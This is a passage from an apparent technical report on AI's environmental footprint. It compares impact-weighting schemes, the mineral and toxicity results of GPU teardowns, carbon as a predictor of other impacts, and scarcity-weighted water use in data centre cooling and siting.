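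A rough check suggests that Mistral AI did not use the footnote's factors for its total. If gold accounted for all 660 kg, a factor of 2.35 would imply 281 kg of gold, the amount in 234,000 of the ordinary servers that Schön and colleagues describe. The standard factor of 52 would imply 12.7 kg, or about 10,600 servers. AI servers differ from ordinary ones and other metals contribute too, but the smaller figure is far more plausible for a company of Mistral AI's size. Only the unpublished inventory could confirm this. If the study did use the footnote's factors, and gold dominated, minerals would exceed carbon about 22-fold under the ecological limits instead of equalling it.

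A much smaller error would also change the result. Under the official EF weights, carbon and minerals would tie if the true mineral figure were 480 kg, a drop of 27%. Measurements changed some results in ADEME's GPU study by more than that, 33%.

The factors are also out of date. van Oers, Guinée and Heijungs (2019), in *Abiotic resource depletion potentials (ADPs) for elements revisited*, recalculated them with newer data on mining and the composition of the Earth's crust. Gold's factor rose from 52 to about 1,500 and copper's from 0.0014 to 0.027. An assessor who adopted the new factors would also have to recalculate the references and limits. Gold's share of the world's depletion would then rise from 37% to 72%, so an AI system whose depletion came mostly from gold could look up to twice as bad as it does now.

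Mixing old and new factors produces much larger errors. Morand and colleagues use a factor of about 0.02 for copper, close to the new value, so their 300 kg for GPT-4 is probably not in the same units as the EF budgets. In the version based on cumulative extraction, the new factors are about 15 times the old ones for copper and 27 times for gold. Dividing 300 kg by those ratios gives 11 to 20 kg, which agrees with the 18.5 kg implied by Falk and colleagues' results. On that reading, GPT-4's training used the mineral budgets of several hundred people rather than 11,000.

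### How often rankings change

In the JRC's comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the EF method, the largest contributor to the score changed in only 6% of datasets. But Andreasi Bassi and colleagues kept the same weights and ten of the 16 sets of characterisation factors, so the comparison is a poor guide to what happens when assessors switch to a different scheme.

The effect is much larger in Green IT's totals for AI worldwide in 2025. The table ranks the five impacts Green IT published, first by ecological limits, as Green IT did, and then using the EF references.

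| Rank | Ecological limits | EF references, equal weights | EF references and official weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climate change | Freshwater eutrophication | Climate change |
| 2 | Fine particles | Fossil fuels | Fossil fuels |
| 3 | Freshwater eutrophication | Minerals | Minerals |
| 4 | Fossil fuels | Climate change | Freshwater eutrophication |
| 5 | Minerals | Fine particles | Fine particles |

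The servers, electricity and emissions are identical in all three columns. Only two of the ten pairs of impacts keep the same order throughout: climate change ranks above fine particles, and fossil fuels rank above minerals. A ministry setting its priorities from the first column would put fine particles second, but with either of the others it would put them last.

A buyer usually needs to rank options, though, and that ranking can stay the same even when different weights change the ranking of impacts. With the EF references, supplier B ranks ahead of supplier C under all four weight sets. C's advantage is its lower water use, but C would rank first only if water's weight rose to about 8.5 times the official value.

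The choice between evaporative and dry cooling in the dry town depends more on the weights. If the power plants draw their water from a wetter region, the two systems tie when water weighs 0.81 as much as climate. Evaporative cooling wins easily under the ecological limits and the official EF weights, but its lead falls to 8% if the assessor leaves out the robustness factors, and dry cooling wins under equal weights. An operator who published only the official score would hide how close the choice is.

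### Choosing without fixed weights

A Pareto comparison removes every option that another option dominates and leaves the buyer to choose among the rest. It uses no weights, so nobody can dispute the eliminations on grounds of values. But it removes fewer options as the list of impacts grows. If ten models had unrelated results on three indicators, about five would remain on average, and with 16 indicators all ten almost always would. Real impacts tend to rise and fall together, so more models would drop out in practice. But a model that is far worse on 15 impacts still remains if it is 1% better on the 16th, and mineral data are so poor that a 1% difference may be an error. An assessor can reduce this problem by ignoring differences smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

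A hard limit on each impact rules out more suppliers. With a cap of 40 m³ of scarcity-weighted water per million answers, the buyer would have to choose supplier C, which uses 20 m³. With a cap of 50 m³, B would qualify at 45 m³ and could be chosen for its lower carbon emissions. The buyer doesn't have to choose a weight for water, but the cap works like one, because extra water below the cap doesn't count against a supplier and no carbon saving can make up for exceeding it. Caps make most sense when they reflect a physical threshold, such as the flow a river needs, and least when the number is arbitrary.

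For the remaining decisions, a range of weights works better than a single set. The assessor works out where the answer changes and asks whether anyone involved would choose weights beyond that point. For the cooling system, the people involved would only have to say whether water matters more or less than 0.81 times as much as climate. With many impact categories, a computer can draw thousands of weight sets at random and count how often each option ranks first, though the percentages depend on which sets the assessor allows.

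Varying only the weights leaves the effect of the references untested. The European Commission's working document mentions internal normalisation, which divides each result by a figure taken from the options themselves, as one way to compare designs. Dividing each result by that of A, the worst supplier in every category, makes C the winner with either the official weights or equal ones. C uses 37% as much water as A, and B uses 83%, a difference that is large relative to A's water use but tiny relative to the world's. An assessor therefore has to vary the references too before calling a result robust.

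### What better data can settle

Some of the disagreement would disappear if developers published the mass of each metal and the place where each cubic metre of water evaporated. Anyone could then recalculate Large 2's results with any set of factors.

Better world totals would help as well, though some errors in them have little effect. Version 3.0 of the EF method listed the world's propane emissions as 5,990 kg a year instead of 5.99 billion kg, and correcting the error changed the reference for smog by only 0.6%. By contrast, the reference for non-cancer toxicity fell by 44%, mostly because the factor for a single gas, carbon monoxide, was set to zero. The Commission planned to finish a new world inventory by the end of 2025 and test it in 2026. Advisers also proposed using planetary boundaries as the references, which the Commission called reasonable but left for later discussion.

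An inventory can't show how much a harm matters. Even the mineral factors depend on a judgement of this sort, since van Oers and colleagues call it a normative choice whether to count one year's mining or everything mined so far. The ecological limits also depend on choices. If Sala and colleagues had set the mineral limit at three quarters of the world's use instead of half, Large 2's minerals would take up 16,200 people's budgets and its carbon would take up 50% more.

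Two of the Commission's advisers suggested basing weights on how many people or ecosystems each impact affects and how severely. Researchers could then investigate part of the dispute, but someone would still have to decide how many cases of lung disease are as bad as the loss of a wetland.

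## Whether a carbon figure predicts the other impacts

If an AI system's impacts all rose and fell together, the choice of weights would matter much less, because any set of weights would rank the options in the same order. A developer could then publish only a carbon figure. Two studies are detailed enough to test whether the impacts do move together. Falk and colleagues took apart an Nvidia A100, and Lees-Perasso and colleagues did a follow-up study of eight cards for ADEME. The two teams overlap and use the same databases, so agreement between their results is not independent confirmation.

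### Taking an A100 apart

Nvidia does not publish a parts list for its cards. Falk and colleagues obtained broken A100s from cloud providers and sorted the components into five groups: the casing, the heatsink (a block of metal that carries heat away from the chip), the circuit board, the voltage regulators, and the main chip with its memory.

They then opened the chips to measure the silicon inside, dissolving the packaging of the smaller ones in hot sulphuric acid. The processor measures 32.4 by 25.8 mm, and each of the six memory chips around it 11.5 by 7.5 mm. The area matters because LCA databases give a chip's impacts per square centimetre of silicon. Large processors also waste more of the wafer, since one speck of dust can ruin a whole processor. Lees-Perasso and colleagues estimate this waste with a standard formula:

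share of processors that work = ((1 − e^(−A × D)) ÷ (A × D))²

A is the processor's area and D is the number of defects per square centimetre, assumed to be 0.1. Nvidia gives the A100's area as 826 mm², so 46% of the processors made would work. Each card sold therefore carries the impacts of more than one processor's worth of silicon.

To find out which metals the card contains, Falk and colleagues ground up every group of components except the casing, burned off the plastic at 500 °C and dissolved the residue in three mixtures of acids. They heated the solutions in a plasma, identified each element by the wavelengths of light it gave off, and used the measurements to correct the generic quantities in the databases. They also allowed for metal lost in the factory, assuming smaller losses for more expensive metals. The databases had no matching production process for 11 of the 46 elements,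 so for those the study counts the depletion of the ore but not the pollution from refining it.

Three years of non-stop work at 400 watts, the card's rated maximum, takes 10,512 kWh of electricity. Their formula also allows for idle time:

electricity = (active power × share of time in use + idle power × share of time idle) × lifespan

They put idle power at 85 watts. A card that is idle half the time would average 242.5 watts and use 485 watt-hours for each hour of useful work, 21% more than a card that is always busy. Its manufacturing impacts per useful hour would double, so idle time raises them much more than it raises the impacts of electricity.

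Falk and colleagues applied these results to BLOOM and GPT-4. GPT-4's training took up the full working lives of about 2,170 cards, against 41 for BLOOM. The two calculations differ only in the number of hours and the electricity grid.

### Training BLOOM and GPT-4

| Impact category | Leading stage | Its share for BLOOM | Its share for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Use | 86.9% | 96.8% |
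| Fossil fuel depletion | Use | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Eutrophication, land | Use | 90.1% | about 97% |
| Acidification | Use | 79% | 90.3% |
| Mineral and metal depletion | Manufacturing | 85.1% | 71.2% |
| Human toxicity, cancer | Manufacturing | 99.6% | 94.5% |

The use phase also causes 86% of GPT-4's scarcity-weighted water use. Manufacturing causes 81% of GPT-4's freshwater eutrophication, but Lees-Perasso and colleagues attribute about 91% of this impact to electricity when the same card trains models in France.

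In their abstract, Falk and colleagues report that manufacturing leads in six of GPT-4's 16 impact categories, but in their results they credit it with a substantial share in only four. Six is the better figure, because both passages put the use phase ahead in ten, which leaves six for manufacturing. The abstract also attributes 96% of BLOOM's climate impact to the use phase, while the results give 87%. The study's tonnages, 38.9 out of 44.7, support the 87%.

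The two cases allow a direct test of carbon as a predictor. The table divides each of GPT-4's impacts by BLOOM's.

| Quantity | GPT-4 ÷ BLOOM |
|---|---|
| GPU-hours and electricity | 53 |
| Carbon | about 220 |
| Mineral and metal depletion | about 63 |
| Human toxicity, cancer | about 56 |
| Fine particles | about 29 |
| Fossil fuel depletion | about 20 |

Scaling up BLOOM's mineral depletion in proportion to carbon would give GPT-4 about 64 kg of antimony equivalent, while the study's own result is about 18.5 kg. The same method would give a figure for cancer-related toxicity that is four times too high. Scaling by GPU-hours would come within about 20% for both, because both depend mostly on how much hardware the run used up.

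The carbon figure's worst prediction is for fossil fuel depletion, which it overestimates 11-fold, even though electricity causes nearly all of both impacts. The fossil fuel category also counts uranium, so a kWh of French electricity scores higher on depletion than one from Iowa while emitting about a fifth of the carbon.

The particle result is harder to believe. It implies that French electricity causes nearly twice as much particle pollution per kWh as Iowa's, although France relies mostly on nuclear power and Falk and colleagues describe Iowa's grid as mainly fossil-fuelled. They took the French figure from a commercial database and built the Iowan one from the state's own power mix, so the two may not cover the same emissions. Outsiders can't check this because the database's owners do not allow publication of the underlying data.

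### The chip and the heatsink

The carbon and mineral impacts also come from different parts of the card. The shares below cover manufacturing only and are calculated from the component results that Lees-Perasso and colleagues publish for the A100.

| Component | Carbon | Fine particles | Water | Minerals | Cancer toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main chip and memory | 83% | 53% | 58% | 3% | 0.2% |
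| Heatsink | 4% | 33% | 28% | 80% | 91% |
| Circuit board | 6% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| Voltage regulators | 6% | 4% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Casing and transport | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Falk and colleagues put the chip's share of carbon slightly lower, at 82%. Chip factories use a lot of energy, and Taiwan, where the study assumes the chips are made, generates most of its electricity from fossil fuels. The heatsink is 98% copper by weight. Mining and refining copper releases toxic by-products, which explains the heatsink's share of the toxicity.

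A designer who looked only at carbon would work on the chip. Halving its manufacturing carbon would save about 52 kg per card, but would reduce the card's mineral depletion by only about 1%, even if the chip's use of metals also halved. The designer would have no reason to look at the heatsink, and might well make it bigger. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the heatsink's copper kept the chip cooler and cut its power draw by 1%. The extra copper would add about 5 kg of carbon, while the electricity saved over three years of training would avoid about 11 kg on the French grid and 58 kg on the American one. The carbon footprint would fall, but the mineral depletion from making the card would rise by 80% and the cancer-related toxicity by about 90%.

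Changing the metal can create a similar conflict. The heatsink of the P100, an older Nvidia card for data centres, accounts for 2.2 kg of carbon and 1.06 g of antimony equivalent. In the RTX A4500, a workstation card, the heatsink accounts for 10.3 kg and 0.21 g. The A4500's heatsink probably contains more aluminium, which takes a lot of energy to smelt but is far less scarce than copper. A carbon target would favour the P100's heatsink, even though its mineral impact is about five times as high.

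However, copper alone can't explain the A100's mineral depletion result. Even if the whole 1.5 kg card were copper, it would score about 2 g of antimony equivalent at the standard factor of 1.37 g per kilogram of copper, but the heatsink alone scores 5.1 g. The rest may come from other metals in the sample, or from metals that the database attributes to copper mining. The case for using less copper is therefore clearer for toxicity than for mineral depletion.

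### What the chemical analysis changed

Correcting the quantities of metal in the A100 card raised its impacts by 3.9% on average, but its carbon impact rose by only 1.8% and its mineral impact by 33%. Falk and colleagues conclude that earlier carbon estimates for the A100 were reasonably accurate, but that assessing the other impacts requires measurements of real hardware.

The second conclusion is well supported, but the first needs a qualification. A chemical analysis can measure the gold in a chip but not the electricity the factory used to make it, which is the main source of the chip's carbon. When Falk and colleagues switched to a database from the Belgian research centre imec, the chip's carbon changed by about 50%. Lees-Perasso and colleagues report that imec's figure is the lower one. Using it would cut the card's estimated embodied carbon from 141 kg to roughly 90 kg. The embodied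 carbon is therefore less certain than the 1.8% suggests, but the error would not carry over to minerals, because the chip contributes so little to them.

### Eight cards compared

ADEME's range of 60 to 150 kg of embodied carbon per card leaves out the GH200, which combines a graphics processor with an ordinary processor and comes to 318 kg. The table covers only manufacturing, because Lees-Perasso and colleagues seem to have used different air freight figures for different cards. Minerals are in grams of antimony equivalent and toxicity is in millionths of a CTUh.

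| Card | Carbon (kg CO2 eq) | Fossil fuels (MJ) | Minerals (g) | Cancer toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 58 | 678 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| P100 | 65 | 890 | 4.7 | 14.4 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 73 | 923 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| RTX A4500 | 100 | 1,350 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| A100, PCIe version | 121 | 1,620 | 3.5 | 16.9 |
| Titan RTX | 123 | 1,780 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| A100, SXM version | 126 | 1,680 | 6.1 | 36.8 |
| GH200, without heatsink | 286 | 3,680 | 27.0 | 15.9 |

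Carbon predicts fossil fuel depletion very well, since every card uses between 12 and 15 MJ of fossil energy per kilogram of CO2 equivalent. Fine particles also follow carbon fairly closely. But mineral depletion per kilogram of CO2 equivalent varies threefold across the cards, and cancer-related toxicity varies about 25-fold. Among the seven cards other than the GH200, differences in carbon account for only about a quarter of the differences in mineral depletion.

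The clearest comparison is between the two versions of the A100, which have the same processor and the same amount of memory. Their carbon figures are 4% apart, but the PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, causes about 42% less mineral depletion and less than half the cancer-related toxicity. It draws at most 250 watts, compared with 400 for the other version, so it probably needs less copper for cooling.

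Some of the gap could come from the method, because the team analysed the metals component by component in the SXM version but only for the whole card in the PCIe version. Readers also can't check the heatsink explanation, because the component table printed for the PCIe version repeats the figures for the GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card.

In the GH200, the connectors for NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link between processors, cause 64% of the mineral depletion but only 0.5% of the manufacturing carbon. Gold contacts are a likely reason, since at the standard factor for gold, a third of a gram would account for all of the connectors' mineral depletion.

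Lees-Perasso and colleagues also assessed the rack that holds four GH200s, which has 11 more of these connectors. The table gives totals for a full rack, including transport and disposal.

| | Carbon (kg CO2 eq) | Minerals (g antimony eq) |
|---|---|---|
| Four GH200 cards | 1,272 | 108 |
| Rack without the cards | 186 | 109 |
| Total | 1,458 | 217 |
| Share from the rack | 13% | 50% |
| Share from NVLink connectors | 1% | 75% |

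An assessor who used carbon to decide which equipment to include might reasonably include only the graphics cards. That would leave out 13% of the carbon but half of the mineral depletion. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* reports a similar pattern for the development of Moshi. Making graphics cards and memory accounts for most of the embodied impacts, but power supplies also matter for resource depletion.

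### Estimating cards nobody has taken apart

Because few assessors can dissolve a graphics card in acid, Lees-Perasso and colleagues turned their results into a model that needs only a few specifications. It takes the weight of the casing and heatsink, the area of the circuit board and the area of silicon, multiplies each by an average impact from the dismantled cards, then adds transport and disposal. They tried it on the 80 GB H100, the successor to the A100.

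| Part of the H100 | Quantity | Carbon (kg CO2 eq) | Minerals (g antimony eq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casing | 0.79 kg | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Heatsink | 0.90 kg | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Circuit board | 296 cm² | 21.6 | 6.3 |
| Processor | about 2,800 mm² of wafer | 122 | 0.5 |
| Memory | about 2,300 mm² of wafer | 80.5 | under 0.01 |
| Transport and disposal | – | 38 | under 0.01 |
| Total | | 273 | 8.9 |

The H100's processor has an area of 814 mm², so most of the silicon in the calculation is waste from faulty processors and the edges of the wafer. Selling partly faulty processors with the bad sections switched off would reduce this waste, which may be one reason the result is higher than Nvidia's own figure.

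The averages work much better for carbon than for minerals. For a heatsink of about 0.8 kg on the SXM version of the A100, they give 4.6 kg of carbon, close to the 4.8 kg in the detailed study, but only 1.5 g of antimony equivalent, less than a third of the study's 5.1 g. The model also attributes 71% of the H100's mineral depletion to the circuit board, which accounts for only 14% in the A100. A designer could rely on the model for carbon but might look for mineral impacts in the wrong part of the card.

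In their 2026 study of graphics card production, Morand and colleagues use a simpler method, adding the impacts of the processor and memory to a fixed amount for everything else. For an A100, this gives about 123 kg of CO2 equivalent, far below the 330 kg they estimated in 2024. Between 2013 and 2025, carbon emissions from producing a card rose while mineral depletion stayed mostly flat.

The model makes the flat line almost inevitable, so the line isn't evidence that newer cards use no more scarce metal. The model assigns each card a fixed 6.05 g of antimony equivalent, which is Lees-Perasso and colleagues' figure for making an entire A100, and the silicon in an A100 adds only about 0.1% to that. Every card in the dataset therefore scores about 6 g, whereas the eight cards in the ADEME study range from 2.5 to 27 g.

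Lees-Perasso and colleagues list several limits to their own model:

- It holds only for the technologies in the cards they studied. Newer processors and memory add layers as well as area, and the databases do not yet account for this.
- Chipmaking needs extremely pure materials, and the databases lack data on the extra purification, so some impacts are too low.
- Results depend on the database, as the imec comparison shows.

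They also did not submit the results to a critical review.

### Training, inference and the electricity grid

Lees-Perasso and colleagues compare a card that trains models with one that answers users' requests. They initially assume that the training card works 65% of the time and the inference card 100%. The two rates look swapped, because they later argue that training is more predictable, so operators can keep training cards busy nearly all the time. This doesn't affect the results, which use 100% for both. But if inference cards work only 65% of the time, their manufacturing impacts per useful hour would be 54% higher than in the study.

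The results differ because the power draw differs. The training card uses 400 watts. For inference the study assumes 125 watts, the middle of the range that researchers recorded over 14 days on a group of cards running BLOOM. The table gives the results for one GPU-hour in France.

| Per GPU-hour | Training | Inference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.4 kWh | 0.125 kWh | −69% |
| Carbon | 48.6 g | 18.9 g | −61% |
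| Fine particles (billionths of a disease case) | 5.7 | 1.9 | −66% |
| Water (litres, scarcity-weighted) | 9.4 | 4.5 | −52% |
| Minerals (mg antimony eq) | 0.27 | 0.24 | −11% |
| Cancer toxicity (billionths of a CTUh) | 1.41 | 1.40 | −1% |

A company that cut carbon per hour by 61% would have reduced mineral depletion by only 11%. Manufacturing also becomes the largest source of water use in the inference case, at 51%, though the study excludes water use from disposal because of a database error.

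Changing the grid instead of the power draw produces a different pattern. These are the totals for one inference card over three years in each country.

| Impact category | France | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon (kg CO2 eq) | 497 | 1,940 | 2,840 |
| Acidification (mol H+ eq) | 2.8 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Fine particles (millionths of a disease case) | 51 | 70 | 118 |
| Water (m³ world eq) | 118 | 122 | 218 |
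| Fossil fuels (MJ) | 39,300 | 40,000 | 46,400 |
| Minerals (g antimony eq) | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Ionising radiation (kBq U-235 eq) | 5,250 | 2,070 | 945 |

Carbon and acidification rise together from France to China, mostly because coal plants emit both carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide. Fossil fuel depletion and water use are nearly the same in France and the United States, although carbon is four times higher in the United States. Ionising radiation falls as carbon rises. In this table, particle pollution is lower in France than in the United States, the reverse of the result for BLOOM and GPT-4.

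### When carbon is a fair guide

The case for relying on a carbon figure is strongest when the grid and the hardware stay the same. A developer in France who cut the power draw of a training run by 10% would cut carbon by about 9%, and fine particles, acidification and ionising radiation by 8 to 10%. Measuring the other three would add little here. Carbon is also GPT-4's largest impact relative to ecological limits, so a developer on a carbon-heavy grid is right to tackle it first.

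A carbon figure fails to predict the other impacts when someone compares sites or hardware, and the mismatch grows as the electricity gets cleaner. Over three years of training, an A100 accounts for about 5,900 kg of CO2 equivalent on the American grid and 1,280 kg on the French one. On a grid with no emissions, the 142 kg from the card itself would remain. Its mineral depletion would be at least 6 g on all three grids.

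Even on an emission-free grid, where manufacturing would cause all the impacts, carbon would not predict the other impacts well. The remaining carbon would come mostly from the energy used to make the chip, while the mineral impacts would come from the metal in the heatsink, board and connectors.

Electricity use and its location, together with GPU-hours and the type of card, predict the full set of impacts much better than carbon does. Lees-Perasso and colleagues publish the impacts of one A100 GPU-hour in all 16 categories, separately for manufacturing and electricity. For 10,000 GPU-hours of training in France, their figures give 486 kg of CO2 equivalent, 2.7 g of antimony equivalent and 94 m³ of scarcity-weighted water, for the cards alone. Readers can't do this calculation if a developer publishes only tonnes of CO2 equivalent, because the same tonnage could come from a few cards on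 coal power or many cards on nuclear power.

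## Whether a litre of water counts the same everywhere

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount wherever it is emitted, but the effect of using a litre of water depends on where and when it evaporates. Arizona in July has almost no water to spare, while a litre that evaporates in a wet region in winter may deprive nobody. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 523 studies of AI's environmental impacts, fewer than 5% of which deal with water use.

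### Withdrawal, consumption and three sources

Operators publish both withdrawal, the water a site takes in, and consumption, the part it doesn't return, and readers often confuse the two. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's own data centres withdrew about 29 billion litres for cooling in 2023 and evaporated more than 23 billion of them. Most of the rest was blowdown, water that operators flush out of cooling towers before minerals build up.

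A cooling system can do well on water consumption and badly on withdrawal, or the reverse. Some power plants take water from a river, warm it and return nearly all of it, so they consume very little but withdraw far more than plants with cooling towers. Water utilities have to size their pipes and treatment works for withdrawal, while consumption reduces the water left for everyone downstream. Comparing one company's withdrawal with another's consumption may therefore rank them in the wrong order.

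AI consumes water at data centres, at the power plants that supply them, and at the factories that make their chips. Water use at the factories is the hardest to track. In *WaterWise*, Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues (2025) estimate it by working back from a server's embodied carbon to the electricity its manufacturer used, then counting the water that power plants needed to generate that electricity. This leaves out the water that the chip factory itself evaporates, so the result is probably too low. In Desroches and colleagues' assessment, manufacturing accounted for nearly 30% of scarcity-weighted water use.

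Assessors usually calculate the other two sources together:

operational water = IT energy × (WUE + PUE × water intensity of the grid)

IT energy is the electricity the computing equipment uses. WUE covers water use at the site, and the water intensity of the grid is the number of litres power plants consume per kWh they generate.

Suppose a company builds two identical data centres, one in California and one in Michigan. Each uses 1 million kWh for computing, has a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1.0, and buys half its power from gas plants and half from nuclear plants. The power mix is an assumption, but Talukder and colleagues calculated the regional water figures per kWh from 2023 records of individual power plants.

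| | California | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants (litres per kWh) | 1.25 | 2.21 |
| Nuclear plants (litres per kWh) | 0 | 3.14 |
| Grid, half of each (litres per kWh) | 0.625 | 2.675 |
| Consumed on site (m³) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Consumed at power plants (m³) | 750 | 3,210 |
| Total (m³) | 1,750 | 4,210 |

California's nuclear figure is zero because the plant cools itself with seawater and returns it. The Michigan site consumes 2.4 times as many litres as the California site. Many studies use one national figure per fuel, such as 0.80 litres for gas and 2.31 for nuclear, which would put both sites at 2,866 m³.

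### How scarcity weighting works

The EF method weights water with a model called AWARE, short for "available water remaining". To get the factor for an area, modellers estimate how much water the area receives in a month, then subtract what people use and what rivers and wetlands need. They compare the remainder with that of a reference area:

factor = water remaining per square metre in the reference area ÷ water remaining per square metre in this area

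A factor of 10 means that the area has a tenth as much water left as the reference. Modellers keep every factor between 0.1 and 100 so that extreme values don't dominate an assessment. Where people and ecosystems already need more water than is available, the remainder would be negative, so the factor is 100.

The EF method uses the world average as its reference. Talukder and colleagues use AWARE-US, a version with monthly factors for every American county and a national reference. Cubic metres weighted with the two versions are therefore in different units, so AWARE-US results should not be divided by the EF references.

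In the example, California is the worse site if its factor is more than 2.4 times Michigan's, a small gap on a scale whose highest value is a thousand times its lowest. With invented factors of 20 for California and 0.5 for Michigan, the weighted totals are 35,000 and 2,105 m³, which makes California about 17 times worse.

This calculation uses one factor per state, but the power plants may stand in a drier or wetter place than the data centre. A fuller version weights each term separately:

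weighted water = IT energy × (WUE × factor at the site + PUE × water intensity of the grid × factor at the power plants)

Talukder and colleagues estimated a water stress factor for the power plants in each region of the American grid by averaging the factors of the counties where the plants stand, weighted by the electricity each plant generates. In several large data centre markets, including Dallas, Las Vegas and Columbus, Ohio, water stress was substantially higher at the power plants than at the data centres. An operator there could report low water stress around its buildings while most of the harm occurred elsewhere.

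### Plain litres or weighted litres

Plain litres are easy to check. A meter records them, an auditor can compare them with the utility's bills, and regulators write permits in volumes. Weighted litres depend on a model, and Talukder and colleagues accept that other hydrological models could give different stress values. A company could therefore cut its weighted figure by changing models, without saving any water. The cap also treats a county that is slightly short of water the same as one in severe deficit. The factor describes an area's present water balance, which a large enough data centre would change.

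The argument for weighting is that comparing sites by litres alone can lead to choosing the wrong one, as in the California example, because the harm also depends on who else needs the water.

Plain litres are better for disclosure, provided the company reports them by place and month, because readers can then apply their own scarcity weights. They could not recover the litres from a single weighted total. The weighted figure is more useful for choosing between sites, because a buyer who ignores scarcity is in effect giving every place a factor of 1.

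The month matters because an annual average can hide a dry summer. Suppose an area has a factor of 1 for nine months and 100 for three, which averages about 26 over the year. A data centre there evaporates 12,000 m³ a year, 70% of it in the three dry months, when it needs the most cooling. Multiplying the yearly total by the average factor gives 309,000 m³. Multiplying month by month gives 844,000 m³, 2.7 times as much.

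Talukder and colleagues found that nearly 75% of 4,147 American data centres faced water stress in at least one month a year. About 30% reached the maximum factor of 100 in at least one month, and 12% were under stress all year.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre designs, has proposed a measure between the two, called WUE+. It multiplies WUE by the ratio of water withdrawals to renewable water in the region, and by the share of the site's water that is drinking quality. Unlike WUE, it rewards operators who cool with treated wastewater. But a site that used only wastewater would score zero however much it evaporated, even if a farm or river had depended on that wastewater. Like WUE, the measure leaves out the water used by power plants.

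### Cooling with water or with electricity

The extra carbon emitted by saving water with dry cooling depends on the grid. In the earlier example, dry cooling saved 1,500 m³ on site and used an extra 200,000 kWh. The table applies those figures to three electricity supplies. The coal and hydropower values come from Jiang and colleagues, and Léobet and colleagues cite the French ones.

| Electricity supply | Extra carbon from dry cooling | Extra water at power plants | Net water saved |
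|---|---|---|---|
| Coal (1,050 g CO2 equivalent and about 1.5 litres per kWh) | 210 tonnes | 310 m³ | 1,190 m³ |
| French grid (21.7 g and 0.86 litres) | 4.3 tonnes | 170 m³ | 1,330 m³ |
| Hydropower (17 g and 17 litres) | 3.4 tonnes | 3,400 m³ | –1,900 m³ |

Dry cooling adds about 176 kg of carbon emissions for each cubic metre of water it saves on site when the electricity comes from coal, and about 3 kg on the French grid. On hydropower, it increases total water use, because generating the extra electricity it needs evaporates more water from reservoirs than the site saves.

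With scarcity weights, the result also depends on where the power plants are. At 1.5 litres per kWh, generating the extra electricity consumes 300 m³ of water, a fifth of the saving on site. Dry cooling therefore increases scarcity-weighted water use only if the scarcity factor at the power plants is more than five times the factor at the data centre. Talukder and colleagues simulated a year of operation in the main American markets and concluded that dry cooling is worthwhile mainly in highly stressed regions, and only if it uses little extra electricity. They also found that rainwater could replace up to 100% of the water used for cooling on site in wet markets, but much less in Phoenix and Denver.

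Some designs reduce carbon and water together. In *Using Life Cycle Assessment to Drive Innovation for Sustainable Cool Clouds* (*Nature*, 2025), Alissa, Nick and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, compared four ways of cooling servers: air cooling, cold plates (metal plates on the chips with liquid running through them) and two kinds of immersion, in which the servers sit in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. They counted impacts from raw materials to disposal for the servers, the building and the grid.

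Compared with air cooling, the liquid methods cut greenhouse gas emissions by up to 21% and energy demand by up to 20%, according to ESG News' *Microsoft, Nature Study Reveals Full Life Cycle Impacts of Datacenter Cooling Technologies*. They cut consumption of blue water, meaning water from rivers, lakes and aquifers, by up to 52%. Teresa Nick of Microsoft told the trade publication Cooling Post that cold plates could be as good as the two immersion methods. Switching from a typical grid to fully renewable electricity cut emissions by 85 to 90% whichever cooling method the operator used, about four times the largest cut from liquid cooling.

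The savings are less impressive for AI than they look. Air cooling can't keep equipment at a stable temperature above about 50 kW per rack, according to *Toxicological and environmental evaluation of the two-phase immersion cooling fluid HFO-153-10mczz-E*, and many AI clusters exceed that density. Those clusters need liquid cooling anyway, so air cooling is not a realistic baseline. The 52% also refers to volume, with no adjustment for scarcity. And a liquid loop only carries heat away from the chips, so the operator still has to release it outdoors by evaporating water or running fans.

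Microsoft has published the model behind the study as *Life Cycle Assessment (LCA) Tools* (2024), so other operators can enter their own figures.

### Choosing where to build

The largest study of the carbon-water conflict in siting covers AI servers in the United States from 2024 to 2030. Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, went through these steps:

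1. They estimated how many AI servers manufacturers could make from the capacity for CoWoS, a chip-packaging process that TSMC almost alone controls.
2. They divided the American share of the servers among the states, using the floor area of large data centres that companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft own or are building.
3. They calculated PUE and WUE for each state from its climate.
4. They took the carbon and water intensity of future electricity from ReEDS, an American government model of the power grid.

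The servers would consume 731 to 1,125 million m³ of water a year and emit 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Power plants account for 71% of the water in the central case. The study leaves out manufacturing.

Xiao and colleagues then ranked areas of the grid by carbon or by water per unit of server energy, and modelled placing all the servers in the best or worst quarter.

| | Best quarter of locations | Worst quarter of locations | Worst ÷ best |
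|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | –49% | +90% | 3.7 |
| Water | –52% | +354% | 9.5 |

Location therefore matters much more for water than for carbon. Choosing sites for low water use also cut carbon emissions, but choosing them for low carbon raised water use because it sent servers to the West Coast and New England, where hydropower supplies much of the electricity.

This result depends on how the assessor counts the water that evaporates from reservoirs. Changing that rule could change Washington State's rating from a bad site for water to a good one. Jiang and colleagues put hydropower at 17 litres per kWh, about 11 times the figure for coal. Talukder and colleagues' regional table has no entry for hydropower. A reservoir often stores water for farms and flood control too, and the same amount evaporates whether or not a data centre buys the electricity. Assigning all of the loss to electricity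 probably overstates the harm, but assigning none would understate it if rising demand led to new dams.

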